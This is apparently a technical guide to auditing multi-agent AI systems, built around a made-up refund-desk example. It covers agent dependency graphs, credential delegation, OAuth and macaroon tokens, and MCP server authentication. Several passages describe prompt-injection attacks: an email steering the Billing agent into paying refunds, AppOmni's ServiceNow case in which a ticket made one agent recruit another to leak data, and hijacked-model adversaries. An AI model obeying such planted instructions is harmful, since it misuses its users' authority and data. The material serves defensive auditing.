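| `read_mail` | Intake | Mailbox login: mail.read | None | Which mailboxes the login opens |
| `query_orders` | Billing | Database role: orders.read, orders.write | Changes orders | Other tables the role can reach |
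| `issue_refund` | Billing | Shop's payment key: refund.create | Pays out money | Any refund limit at the payment service |
| `send_email` | Notify, with an employee's approval | mail.send; credential not in the code | Sends mail outside the shop | Server's operator, version and current tools |
| `case-notes` session | All three agents | None | Keeps text from emails | How long each process runs |

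The system has 13 components if each prompt and the approval rule are counted separately: three agents, three prompts, one model, four tools, one session and one guard. There are 16 bindings. Nine bind the three agents to their prompts, the model and the session. The other seven are four tool bindings, two handoffs and the approval rule on `send_email`.

Two of the unknowns are easy to miss in the code. The code doesn't set a model for any agent, so they all use the SDK's default, which an upgrade could change. The session has a name but no database file, so the SDK keeps it in memory until the process stops. If the shop starts a new process for every email, the notes disappear after each case. If one process runs all day, every customer's case shares the same session, and text from a stranger's email may still be in Billing's input when it later handles someone else's refund.

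## Building the dependency graph from source code

The 16 bindings in the refund desk's inventory show what each agent can use, but not which way a task or text can travel. The entry for `case-notes` would look the same whether Intake's notes reached Notify or Notify's drafts reached Intake. An agent dependency graph adds directed edges, which an auditor needs to follow a stranger's email towards a refund.

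AgentFlow, the analyser by Wang, Hou and colleagues, builds this graph from Python source code in three stages. It first turns the code into a list of short facts, then works out the dependencies inside each agent, and finally connects the agents to one another. An auditor can do the same by hand for a program as small as the refund desk.

### Nodes and edges

AgentFlow's graph has six types of node.

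| Node | AgentFlow's term | In the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Intake, Billing, Notify |
| Prompt | Prompt | Each agent's instructions |
| Model | Model | The SDK's default model |
| Tool, MCP server or skill | Capability | `read_mail`, `query_orders`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` |
| Memory | Memory state | The `case-notes` session |
| Guard | Control policy | The approval rule on `send_email` |

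Three graphs share these nodes. In the binding graph, undirected edges join each agent to the components that the program attaches to it, including any agent it can hand off to. The control graph has a directed edge from each agent to every tool it may call and every agent it may hand off to, so an edge from Intake to Billing doesn't imply that Billing can return a case to Intake.

The data graph records where information may go. It allows six kinds of edge:

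- from a prompt to an agent
- from an agent to a tool, for the arguments of a call
- from a tool to an agent, for the result
- from one agent to another, for a message, a task result or the content of a handoff
- from an agent to memory, for a write
- from memory to an agent, for a read

None of these connects one tool directly to another. If `read_mail` saved attachments in a folder and `query_orders` imported files from it, text would pass between the tools without any agent handling it, and an auditor would have to add that edge by hand.

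In the control graph, AgentFlow represents an unguarded tool call as an edge from the agent to the tool. If a guard protects the call, AgentFlow uses two edges instead, one from the agent to the guard and one from the guard to the tool. For example, Notify's use of the mail server becomes Notify → approval → `send_email`. No direct edge remains, so every control path from Notify to the tool passes through the approval node.

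This rule can create a false path when one guard protects several actions. If the shop also required approval for refunds and the graph had only one approval node, the graph would contain the path Notify → approval → `issue_refund`, even though Notify can't call `issue_refund`. Giving each guarded action its own guard node avoids the problem.

### Turning code into facts

AgentFlow has a registry of rules that define what each framework's constructs mean. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, `@function_tool` turns the function below it into a tool, `HostedMCPTool(...)` creates an MCP tool that may have an approval rule, and `Agent(...)` binds an agent to its prompt, model and tools.

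The registry covers 143 constructs in five frameworks: 48 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, 31 in Semantic Kernel, 27 in LangChain and LangGraph (which the developers count as one framework), 22 in LlamaIndex and 15 in CrewAI. One construct can have several effects. For example, LangGraph's `Command(update=..., goto=...)` changes the program's shared state and selects the next step, so it produces both data and control edges.

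The registry covers data flow unevenly. It has 12 data-flow constructs for the OpenAI Agents SDK and only three for LangChain and LangGraph, although those two frameworks account for 3,823 of the 5,399 projects the developers collected. Three may be enough if most data in those frameworks passes through a few constructs, but someone auditing a LangGraph program should check the data edges first.

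Recognising a construct is only half of the job, because developers rarely write every tool's name inside the call that creates the agent. The refund desk's code could just as well look like this:

```python
# tools.py
refund = issue_refund
money_tools = [query_orders, refund]

# agents.py
from tools import money_tools

billing = Agent(name="Billing", instructions="...",
                tools=money_tools, handoffs=[notify])
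```

The file that creates Billing no longer mentions refunds. To recover the binding, an analyser has to follow `money_tools` to the other file, find `refund` in the list and determine that `refund` is another name for `issue_refund`. Tracing such names to the objects they refer to is called alias resolution.

AgentFlow uses an existing analyser for this, described in *YASA* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The analyser translates Python, JavaScript, Java and Go into a common syntax tree, then performs points-to analysis, which works out the objects each variable may refer to. It has extra rules for language-specific features, such as Python's decorators (markers like `@function_tool` that modify a function).

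YASA's translation also simplifies a Python list comprehension into a variable declaration and a loop, so a tool list such as `[t for t in all_tools if t.enabled]` needs no special treatment. An over-approximating analyser that can't evaluate `t.enabled` has to include every tool in `all_tools`.

Ant Group, the financial technology company where several of YASA's developers work, ran YASA on more than 100 million lines of code in about 7,300 conventional applications and confirmed 92 previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that YASA can follow values through large programs, but the trial did not test AgentFlow's rules for agents.

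After alias resolution, AgentFlow writes down what it has found as facts with a fixed vocabulary. For Notify and its mail tool, they would look roughly like this:

```text
AgentDef      Notify
MCPDef        send_email
PolicyDef     approval
BindMCP       Notify       send_email
Call          Notify       send_email
BranchIf      approval     send_email
ToolCallArg   Notify       send_email
ToolCallRet   send_email   Notify
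```

The same eight facts could describe a CrewAI agent with a guarded mail tool. The later stages use only these facts, so they don't need a separate version for each framework.

### Connecting the facts

AgentFlow starts with the facts about each individual agent. Each definition becomes a node and each binding becomes an edge in the binding graph. `Call` produces a control edge, and a matching `BranchIf` redirects it through the guard. Prompts, tool arguments and tool results produce data edges. At the end of this stage, the refund desk's graph has three separate pieces, one for each agent and its tools.

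The next stage connects the extracted components with edges. A handoff from Intake to Billing produces two facts. `Transfer(Intake, Billing)` becomes a control edge, and `InterAgentMsg(Intake, Billing)` becomes a data edge because Billing receives the conversation.

Some frameworks let the program choose the next agent at run time from a declared list. AgentFlow adds an edge to each agent on that list. But the list can be wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, found that the routing code in LangChain's own `create_agent` function could return the label `model` when the table of permitted destinations had no such entry, which crashed the program. An auditor should compare the destinations that the routing code can return with those on the list.

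Agents can also exchange information without a handoff. If one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, AgentFlow adds the path *writer → store → reader* to the data graph. In the refund desk, that path is Intake → `case-notes` → Notify.

This rule works only if the analyser knows which agents use the store. The session appears twice in the refund desk's code, once where it is created and once in `Runner.run(intake, ..., session=session)`. AgentFlow's published example has the same structure, and its facts list the session only for the agent that starts the run. Someone who copied the example would attach `case-notes` only to Intake and miss the path to Notify. To build the correct graph, the analyser needs to know that the SDK applies the session to the whole run, which the shop's code doesn't show.

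It is safer to identify a store by its file or address than by a variable name. Two programs may open the same database file through sessions with different variable names, and an analyser that compares those names would treat the file as two separate stores.

### The refund desk's graph

All three agents use the same model, and each has a fixed prompt that outsiders can't edit. Leaving the prompts and the model out of the graph makes it easier to read and removes none of the routes that start at the email. Nine nodes remain: three agents, four tools, one session and one guard.

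| Graph | Kind of edge | Edges | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Agent and tool | Intake – `read_mail`; Billing – `query_orders`; Billing – `issue_refund`; Notify – `send_email` | 4 |
| Binding | Agent and agent | Intake – Billing; Billing – Notify | 2 |
| Binding | Agent and session | Intake – `case-notes`; Billing – `case-notes`; Notify – `case-notes` | 3 |
| Control | Unguarded tool call | Intake → `read_mail`; Billing → `query_orders`; Billing → `issue_refund` | 3 |
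| Control | Handoff | Intake → Billing; Billing → Notify | 2 |
| Control | Guarded tool call | Notify → approval; approval → `send_email` | 2 |
| Data | Tool arguments | Intake → `read_mail`; Billing → `query_orders`; Billing → `issue_refund`; Notify → `send_email` | 4 |
| Data | Tool results | `read_mail` → Intake; `query_orders` → Billing; `issue_refund` → Billing; `send_email` → Notify | 4 |
| Data | Handoff content | Intake → Billing; Billing → Notify | 2 |
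| Data | Session | Intake → `case-notes`; `case-notes` → Notify | 2 |

The graph has nine binding edges, seven control edges and 12 data edges. Only nine of the inventory's 16 bindings become binding edges because this graph omits the three for prompts and the three for the model, and the approval rule now appears as the two guarded edges in the control graph.

The two session edges follow the desk's design, in which Intake writes the notes and Notify reads them. But the code doesn't restrict which agents can use the session, so a stricter over-approximation would include read and write edges for all three agents, adding four edges and bringing the data graph to 16.

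Within a single case, the four extra edges don't expose any more agents or tools to the email's text, because it can already reach all of them. They matter if several cases share a session, because text that Billing or Notify writes during one case could then reach Intake during the next. The shop's deployment settings determine which version of the graph is right.

An auditor can use the table to trace the suspicious refund. The data graph contains `read_mail` → Intake → Billing → `issue_refund`, so the stranger's text may influence the refund's arguments. The control graph contains Intake → Billing → `issue_refund`, so the program permits the call, and there is no guard on that path. AgentFlow's prompt-to-tool query combines the two graphs in a similar way.

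An auditor who looked only at the data graph would miss the approval node that guards `send_email`, because that node appears only in the control graph. The data edge runs directly from Notify to the tool, since a guard doesn't change where the message text goes.

### Why the inventory query returns too much

Once the graph exists, a short query should be able to produce the agent BOM. AgentFlow's published definition amounts to this:

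> BOM(P) = all pairs (a, x) in which a is an agent, x is a component, and a path of one or more binding edges leads from a to x

The phrase "one or more" makes the query match too many pairs, because binding edges have no direction. One path leads from Intake to Billing and on to `issue_refund`. Another leads from Notify back through Billing to Intake and then to `read_mail`. The query therefore pairs every agent with every tool in the refund desk. It also pairs each agent with itself, since a path can follow an edge out and back.

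| How to read the query | Intake's tools | Billing's tools | Notify's tools | Agent-tool pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One binding edge | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| A path that follows handoffs forward | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| A path in either direction, as in the definition | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Only the version with four pairs matches the program's tool lists. The version with eight is useful for finding which tools an agent can trigger through the agents it hands off to. The version with 12 is of little use to an auditor because it would be the same if Intake could issue refunds directly.

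Removing the handoffs wouldn't fix the query, because all three agents would still share the `case-notes` session and a path could run through it from Intake to Billing's tools. In a full graph with one node per model, two unrelated agents would be connected merely because they used the same model.

An inventory should use single edges:

> BOM(P) = all pairs (a, x) in which a is an agent and one binding edge joins a to x

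AgentFlow's software may already use the corrected definition. In the BOM comparison, it reported fewer agent-tool bindings than tools, whereas the published definition would produce at least one pair for every tool connected to any agent, and several pairs per tool in a program with several agents. The error is probably in the published formula rather than the software, but an analyser written from the paper should still use the corrected version.

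### Comparison with simpler parsers

Many scanners analyze only the abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the structure of the source code. A scanner can find each call to `Agent(...)` and copy the names in its tool list. This approach is fast and fairly easy to extend to another framework. It works on the refund desk's original code, where each list contains the tools' own names. But in the rewritten version, a scanner that reads only the call would list Billing's tools as `money_tools`.

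AgentFlow's developers compared it with two open-source parsers, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar. Agent-Wiz has a separate parser for each of ten frameworks, according to its maker, Repello AI, in *repello agent wiz*. It extracts agents, tool functions, transitions between agents and chains of tool calls, and saves them as nodes and edges in a JSON file. According to the package page *agentic radar*, Agentic Radar supports five frameworks, draws a workflow diagram, and identifies the tools and MCP servers that the agents use.

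Both parsers cover systems that AgentFlow does not, including AutoGen and the low-code tool n8n. According to their instructions, the user names one framework per scan. If a program combines two frameworks, an auditor would need to run two scans and add any edges between the two parts by hand.

For the comparison, the developers chose 60 open-source projects, 20 each from the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain/LangGraph and CrewAI. They sampled by project size so that neither small examples nor large repositories would dominate, then converted the three tools' output into common categories.

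| Result | AgentFlow | Agentic Radar | Agent-Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 59 | 31 | 60 |
| Median nodes per project | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Median edges per project | 28 | 2 | none |
| Agents | 738 | 149 | 284 |
| Tools, MCP servers and skills | 314 | 54 | 35 |
| Prompts | 599 | 32 | none |
| Models | 180 | 41 | 54 |
| Memory stores | 39 | none | none |
| Guards | 60 | none | none |
| Binding edges | 973 | 73 | 97 |
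| Control edges | 639 | 352 | 185 |
| Data edges | 1,222 | none | none |

AgentFlow ran out of time on one large project, and Agentic Radar failed on 29. Agent-Wiz completed every project but found no edges in more than half of them.

The medians probably make Agentic Radar look weaker than it was on the projects it could read. It completed 31 projects, and the median of 31 whole numbers is a whole number, so a median of 2.5 nodes must come from a different set of projects. The developers most likely counted the 29 failures as empty graphs, in which case the median mostly reflects how often the tool failed.

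Per completed project, AgentFlow found an average of about 33 nodes and 48 edges, Agentic Radar about nine nodes and 14 edges, and Agent-Wiz about six nodes and five edges. Agentic Radar averaged slightly more control edges than AgentFlow (11.4 versus 10.8), but this doesn't show that it is better at control flow, because the projects it completed may differ from the rest. The averages suggest that AgentFlow's advantage is mainly in other kinds of edge.

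A graph with more nodes and edges isn't necessarily more accurate, since an analyser that connected every agent to every tool would report many edges, most of them false. As with the BOMs, the developers checked AgentFlow's graphs by hand but published no accuracy figure. The comparison does show that AgentFlow recovers whole categories that the parsers leave out. Without data edges, memory stores and guards, an auditor can't trace the stranger's email through the session or see that somebody approves outgoing mail.

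A small program with a known graph is a better test of accuracy. The refund desk has 28 edges. A scanner that reports 40 edges, including all 28, has found the whole graph, but 30% of its output is wrong. A scanner that reports only 14 edges, all correct, has missed half of the graph. Median counts would rank the first scanner higher without showing its false edges or the second scanner's missing ones.

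### Speed and size

On the full collection of 5,399 projects, AgentFlow took a median of 14.17 seconds per project, and 95% of projects took no more than 163.54 seconds. This is fast enough for scheduled audits and, for most projects, for a check before each release. These runs used a server with 128 processor cores and about a terabyte of memory, so an ordinary build machine may be slower.

The median graph had 208 nodes and 206 edges, and the largest had 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 60-project test, which drew on the same collection but had a median of 17 nodes. The median number of extracted facts was only 43, too few to define 208 components. The larger figures probably count items that the developers dropped when converting the output into common categories. The 60-project figures are therefore a better guide to how much a person would have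 to read.

### What the graph leaves out

A developer can connect agents without using any of the framework's constructs for it. The refund desk could replace its handoffs with a few lines of ordinary Python:

```python
specialists = {"billing": billing, "notify": notify}

result = await Runner.run(intake, message)
chosen = specialists[result.final_output]
await Runner.run(chosen, message)
```

Intake's output now selects the next agent, and the program contains no `handoffs=` list. AgentFlow reports that its analysis is less effective on custom orchestration like this. It would probably find the agents and their tools but miss the transfer from Intake to Billing, so the graph would lack the path from the email to the refund. To be safe, an auditor should add an edge from Intake to every agent in the dictionary.

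Dynamic tool binding leaves unknown entries in the inventory and also leaves edges out of the graph. The analyser can add an edge to every tool that a list might contain, but only if the code names those tools.

AgentFlow also covers only Python. YASA can parse three other languages, but somebody still has to write the rules for each agent framework in those languages. If Billing called a refund service written in TypeScript, the graph would stop at that call, even if the service contained its own agents.

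The rules can go out of date. AgentFlow's registry contains about 2,900 lines of specifications, and a rule can stop matching when a framework release renames a parameter. The next scan would then miss the edges that depend on that rule, and someone comparing the new graph with the previous one might think a developer had removed the connection. An auditor should check that the analyser supports the framework version in the lock file.

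Users of ordinary call graphs face the same difficulty. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) notes that call-graph tools give no warning when they fail to resolve a construct, so users can't tell where edges are missing. The study tested three established call-graph tools and no agent programs, but the problem it describes suggests a sensible practice for both. When an analyser can't resolve a tool list or the next agent, it should add a node marked "unresolved" to the graph for an auditor to investigate.

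### Reading the object instead of the source

Another way to recover the graph is to let the framework build it. In LangGraph, for instance, the program calls `add_node` and `add_edge` at startup to create an object that contains the whole workflow. Chen and colleagues' analyser, APSIS, reads this object without running the workflow. *Agentproof* (2026) similarly extracts a common graph for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK through their own interfaces.

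Aliases cause much less trouble in this approach. By the time the object exists, Python has resolved `money_tools` to the actual tools and run any loop that assembled the list at start-up. The object still won't include a tool that the program adds later for a particular customer.

APSIS requires someone to run the program's set-up code. This may require the program's packages, settings and credentials, and it is risky when the repository comes from a stranger. For workflows from visual builders such as Flowise, APSIS can read an exported file instead. AgentFlow needs only the text of the source files.

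APSIS supports more than 150 constructs and node types in six frameworks. It doesn't support the OpenAI Agents SDK, so it would need a new front end to analyse the refund desk. When APSIS can't resolve an edge statically, it treats the edge as unsafe. This causes some false alarms, but leaving the edge out could hide a problem without any warning.

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 known workflow faults, such as endless loops and lost updates, along with the repaired version of each. It found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its reports were correct. CodeQL, a general-purpose analyser from GitHub, found about 7% when it searched the Python source, and the frameworks' own checks found none. These results support the earlier point that an analyser needs to account for how the framework works, but the percentages don't apply to delegation because the faults aren't authorisation gaps.

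In the test, APSIS found half of the faults by checking only the graph's structure, meaning its unlabeled nodes and edges. It found another 46 when it could also use labels that describe how each part behaves, such as whether a step requires a certain input or how a shared store combines simultaneous writes.

A delegation audit also needs labels that show what each tool can do. In the refund desk's graph, `query_orders` and `read_mail` are both tools with one control edge leading to them, although `query_orders` can change the shop's orders and `read_mail` can only read mail. AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), starts from sensitive operations and attaches evidence about guards and trust boundaries to them. AgentFlow's graph represents framework connections and doesn't trace what happens inside a tool, so it doesn't show whether the body of `query_orders` accepts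 any SQL statement or only a fixed lookup.

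## Finding out what authority each handoff passes on

The refund desk's graph has an edge from Intake to Billing and another from Billing to `issue_refund`, but neither shows whose authority the refund is issued under. The payment service might receive the shop's key, an employee's login token or a token that covers a single order. The edges would look the same in every case, but a stranger's email could do much more damage if the service receives the shop's key than if it receives a token for one order.

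For this reason, Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs. A delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, while a provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. AgentFlow's data graph is close to the provenance graph. To build the delegation graph, an auditor has to add credentials to the control graph, and most credentials appear outside the lines of code that define the agents.

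### Three ways to pass authority

A handoff in the refund desk carries the conversation but no credential. All three agents run in one process, so authority enters when a tool's code contacts a service. The line to look for is inside `issue_refund`, and it could take any of these forms:

```python
# Service credential: the shop's own key
token = os.environ["SHOP_PAYMENT_KEY"]

# Forwarded token: whatever the caller presented
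token = ctx.context.caller_token

# Attenuated token: a narrower one for this task
token = exchange_token(ctx.context.caller_token,
                       audience="https://payments.example",
                       scope="refund.create")
```

With a service credential, Billing uses the shop's key whoever wrote the email. The refund desk works this way.

Such credentials usually appear in configuration as environment variables or launch arguments. Among the official MCP servers that peteski22 (2025) gives as examples, Grafana's took a service account token from an environment variable, GitHub's took a personal access token, and Stripe's took a secret key on the command line. The GitHub token belongs to a person, but it has the same effect as a service credential if the server uses it for every caller.

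The program can forward a token only if the caller has one, and a stranger who sends an email doesn't. But suppose an employee starts each case from the shop's admin page, and the program keeps her login token for its tools to use. Billing would then act with all of her authority, including permissions its task doesn't need. Those extra permissions matter most if someone steals the token or if a tool is flexible enough to use them.

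Forwarding appears in code as a line that copies the incoming `Authorization` header into an outgoing request. Apollo's *Limitations* documents an MCP server that passes the caller's token straight to the API behind it. Apollo says it does this because many company APIs need the user's identity to decide which records to show. Forwarding has an advantage over a shared key because the payment service can refuse the employee's token if she has no right to issue refunds, whereas it would accept the shop's key.

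An attenuated token grants only the permissions needed for the task. To find where code creates one, an auditor should look for a request to a token service or a library call that adds a restriction to an existing token. The auditor should also check the scope in the request, because a program that asks for every permission in the original token gets a new token with the same permissions.

| Credential Billing uses | What the payment service can check | What a planted instruction can achieve |
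|---|---|---|
| The shop's key | The key is valid | Any refund the key permits |
| An employee's whole token | The employee may issue refunds | Any refund the employee may issue |
| A token for order 1042, up to $40 | The order and amount match the token | A refund of up to $40 on order 1042 |

The last row depends on who chose order 1042. If Intake's model copied the number from the email into the token request, the stranger chose it. Ordinary code should select the order instead, for instance by looking up a logged-in customer's purchases.

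### Borrowed authority in ServiceNow

Forwarding a user's authority can go wrong even when every access rule works as designed. The security company AppOmni found an example in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Now Assist agents can find one another and divide a task among themselves, and by default they run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction.

An AppOmni researcher used a low-privileged account to put instructions in a ticket. When an administrator's agent later read the ticket, it recruited a more capable agent, which copied information that the low-privileged account had no right to see. Both agents acted with the administrator's authority, even though the instructions came from the low-privileged account.

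ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researcher describing it as "expected behavior" under certain default settings. The AI Agent Index classes the finding as risk research, not an incident, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks. The test still shows that the path worked on the real platform.

An auditor who looks for handoffs in code might miss this path, because agents that an administrator deploys to the same channel join one team by default and can discover each other. The graph should therefore include a directed edge for every possible handoff between discoverable agents on a team, or 20 edges for a team of five. AppOmni recommends separate teams for separate tasks and human supervision of tools that change records or send email.

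The AI Agent Index also describes two access settings that are easy to confuse. One controls who can discover or invoke an agent, and the other controls which data the agent can use once it's invoked. A strict invocation setting wouldn't have stopped the test, because the administrator was allowed to invoke the agent.

### How a token can get narrower

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, and the service that holds the account checks this token on every request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

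OAuth Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe the form that suits agents. The agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the user's token, and receives a new token that names both. If an employee called Dana started the case, Billing's token could contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
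  "act": {"sub": "agent:billing",
          "act": {"sub": "agent:intake"}},
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "refund.create",
  "exp": 1791370800
}
```

The `sub` field names the user, and `act` names the agent acting for her, with the previous agent nested inside `act`. The other fields give the intended service, the permission and the expiry time. The payment service can now log that Billing acted for Dana. However, under RFC 8693, earlier agents in the chain are listed only for information, not for access decisions, so the service can't use Intake's involvement as a reason to refuse a refund.

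Token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server at every hop. Capability tokens avoid this by letting whoever holds a token narrow it offline. A macaroon, the best-known kind, does so with a chain of signatures:

> σ₀ = HMAC(K, id)
>
> σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, c₁)
>
> σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, c₂)

HMAC is a function that computes a signature from a key and a text. K is the issuer's secret key, id identifies the token, and c₁ and c₂ are restrictions called caveats. Suppose the shop's case system holds a refund token with signature σ₀. It adds the caveat "order = 1042", computes σ₁ and gives Billing the token with σ₁ but without σ₀. Billing can add "amount ≤ 40" in the same way. It can't remove the order caveat, because that would require σ₀, which nobody can compute from σ₁. The payment service uses K to recompute the chain of signatures, then checks every caveat.

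A service needs the secret K to verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one. Biscuit expresses restrictions as rules in Datalog, a logic language.

In the refund desk, a case system has to supply the original token because Intake's only permission is `mail.read`, and no caveat can turn that into `refund.create`. The component that supplies `refund.create` must hold that permission itself and first check what the customer may request.

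*AIP* (2026), Prakash's proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol, combines two token formats. A single call to an MCP server uses a 356-byte signed token. A longer chain uses Biscuit tokens, which grow by 340 to 380 bytes per block. In a multi-agent test with a live model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The same tests compared the protocol with unauthenticated calls and plain signed tokens, but not with a real OAuth 2.1 system. They therefore don't show how much the protocol would improve on a well-configured existing system. The paper lists that comparison as future work, along with trials between organisations.

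Adoption is harder. Kolhe reported in *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (March 2026) that no major identity provider supported macaroons or Biscuit natively. He works on agent security at Okta, one of those providers, so he is well placed to know but has a commercial interest. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If one service calls a permission `refund.create` and another calls it `payments.write`, software can't determine whether a handoff has narrowed the permission.

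Existing services also limit the choice. GitLab's *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue report about an MCP server, argues that the APIs behind such servers rarely support delegation. It proposes a configuration setting with three modes: `passthrough`, `service_account` and `oauth_client`. A setting like this gives an auditor a good indication of how the server authenticates to the next service, though `oauth_client` alone wouldn't prove that the token is narrowly scoped.

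### Testing delegation against a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose testing these arrangements by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs and asking whether the agent can still exceed the authority delegated to it. Under this assumption, instructing Billing in its prompt to refuse suspicious refunds provides no protection.

They consider four adversaries, which would look like this in the refund desk:

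- Confused deputy: an email leads Billing to pay a refund that the shop never intended.
- Token theft and replay: someone copies the payment key from a log and uses it from another machine.
- Privilege escalation through prompt injection: an email leads Billing to change an order when its task was only to look one up.
- Compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over Billing and uses every permission it has, including those its current task doesn't need.

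From these they derive eight requirements. The right-hand column below applies each requirement to the refund desk.

| Requirement | Meaning | The refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Provenance | Cryptographic evidence traces authority at every hop to a human's grant | Absent: the payment service sees only the shop's key |
| R2 Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow authority | Absent: the handoff carries no token to narrow |
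| R3 Sender constraint | A credential works only for the program that received it | Absent for payments: a copied key works elsewhere |
| R4 Short lifetime | Credentials expire soon after issue | Unknown: the code shows no expiry times |
| R5 Rotation | The system replaces keys and secrets automatically | Unknown |
| R6 Revocation | A withdrawn permission stops working promptly | Coarse: cancelling the payment key stops all refunds |
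| R7 Audit | A tamper-evident record links each privileged action to its delegation chain | Absent: agents can write to the notes, which disappear when the process stops |
| R8 Enforcement outside the model | Separate software decides whether an action may proceed | Partial: only outgoing mail needs approval |

R8 matters most because a hijacked model could otherwise approve its own request. The check on outgoing mail counts towards R8 because the program waits for an employee to approve the mail, whatever the model outputs.

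Dantuluri and Sundi then built a "default runtime" to represent common practice. It gives the main agent one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and the model decides whether each action is permissible. All four adversaries succeeded, which was almost certain because the runtime deliberately meets none of the eight requirements. The runtime also represents only systems that forward a token. In the refund desk, someone who took over Billing could reach orders and refunds but not the mail server, because Billing has no mail tool.

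Their assessment of real frameworks is more informative, although the methods varied.

| Framework | Method | Requirements that the defaults provide |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Execution with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspection of the tool-execution code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspection of the tool-execution code | None |
| MCP authorisation, July 2026 | Analysis of the specification | Some, mostly in part |

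In the LangGraph test, a script took the model's place and requested a tool call outside the agent's task, and LangGraph ran it. This fairly tests whether the framework itself blocks such a request. It doesn't show how often a real model would make the request after reading a hostile email, or whether a deployed product has its own check. None of these frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add one.

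Dantuluri and Sundi cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic with a similar result for LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. Neither study covers the OpenAI Agents SDK, so an auditor of the refund desk would have to establish the SDK's defaults separately.

The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines of Python that sits between agents and tools. At each handoff it issues a short-lived token that covers only the receiver's task and works only for that receiver. The broker blocked all four adversaries and 11 direct attacks on its design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 available actions under the broad token.

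The 1.5 figure is the average size of the tasks in those scenarios, so it would be larger for a program that delegates broader tasks. A stolen token also worked when the attacker could impersonate the program it belonged to. The broker also can't distinguish a wanted action from an unwanted one within the same task. If Billing held a token to refund order 1042, a planted instruction could still make Billing use it.

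Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker, integrated it with the frameworks or tested it with a live model. Two of their tables also rate MCP inconsistently. In one, MCP gets partial credit for rotation and revocation and none for audit, and in the other, the reverse. The specification itself is a safer source for MCP.

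### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from the environment, which often means a service credential. A server that supports authorisation over HTTP should follow the specification's OAuth rules. The most important of these for delegation are:

- The client must name the server for which it wants a token.
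- The server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for it.
- The server must reject tokens meant for other services.
- The server must not pass the client's token on to another API.

If the server calls another API, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from that API's authorisation server. Apollo's forwarding therefore conflicts with the current rules, and Apollo acknowledges a possible conflict in its documentation.

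The specification doesn't define how the separate token should represent the original user. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that the rules cover the agent's access to the MCP server but leave the next call to the developer. An open request in the protocol's repository would add token exchange on the user's behalf. Until the protocol has such a rule, a server can't forward the token it receives, but it can comply fully while using one powerful service account for every customer.

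Scopes can also grow during a task. When a token lacks a permission, the server should name the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers this scope and all the scopes it requested before. A client that starts with `orders.read` and later needs `orders.write` and `refund.create` ends up requesting all three. An auditor should therefore record every scope the client could obtain, since the first token may include only one.

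Otsuka and colleagues criticise MCP because an agent that authenticates to a server gets access to all of its tools. Under the July 2026 specification, a server may require different scopes for different operations but doesn't have to, so whether the criticism applies depends on the server. The specification also only recommends short token lifetimes, so Dantuluri and Sundi are generous in giving full credit for R4.

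The core specification has no mechanism for narrowing authority as it passes from agent to agent, or for proving which agents took part. It covers connections between clients and servers, so it doesn't govern the handoff from Intake to Billing. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as six refinements that introduce no fundamentally new authorisation concepts. Optional extensions can add other mechanisms, so an auditor should ask whether a server uses one.

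### How remote MCP servers authenticate callers

Many deployed servers don't ask for credentials. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each address an MCP greeting and identified 7,973 live servers from the responses. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were real MCP servers.

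| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without obvious sensitive data, so the 40.55% isn't the share of business systems open to strangers. One server in the selection, however, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. The search engines also miss servers on private networks.

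The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for faults in the login process and found 325, with at least one in every server. In 96.6% of the servers, a fault involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with the authorisation server. Most servers accepted any return address from an anonymous program, so an attacker who tricked a user into approving access could receive the login code.

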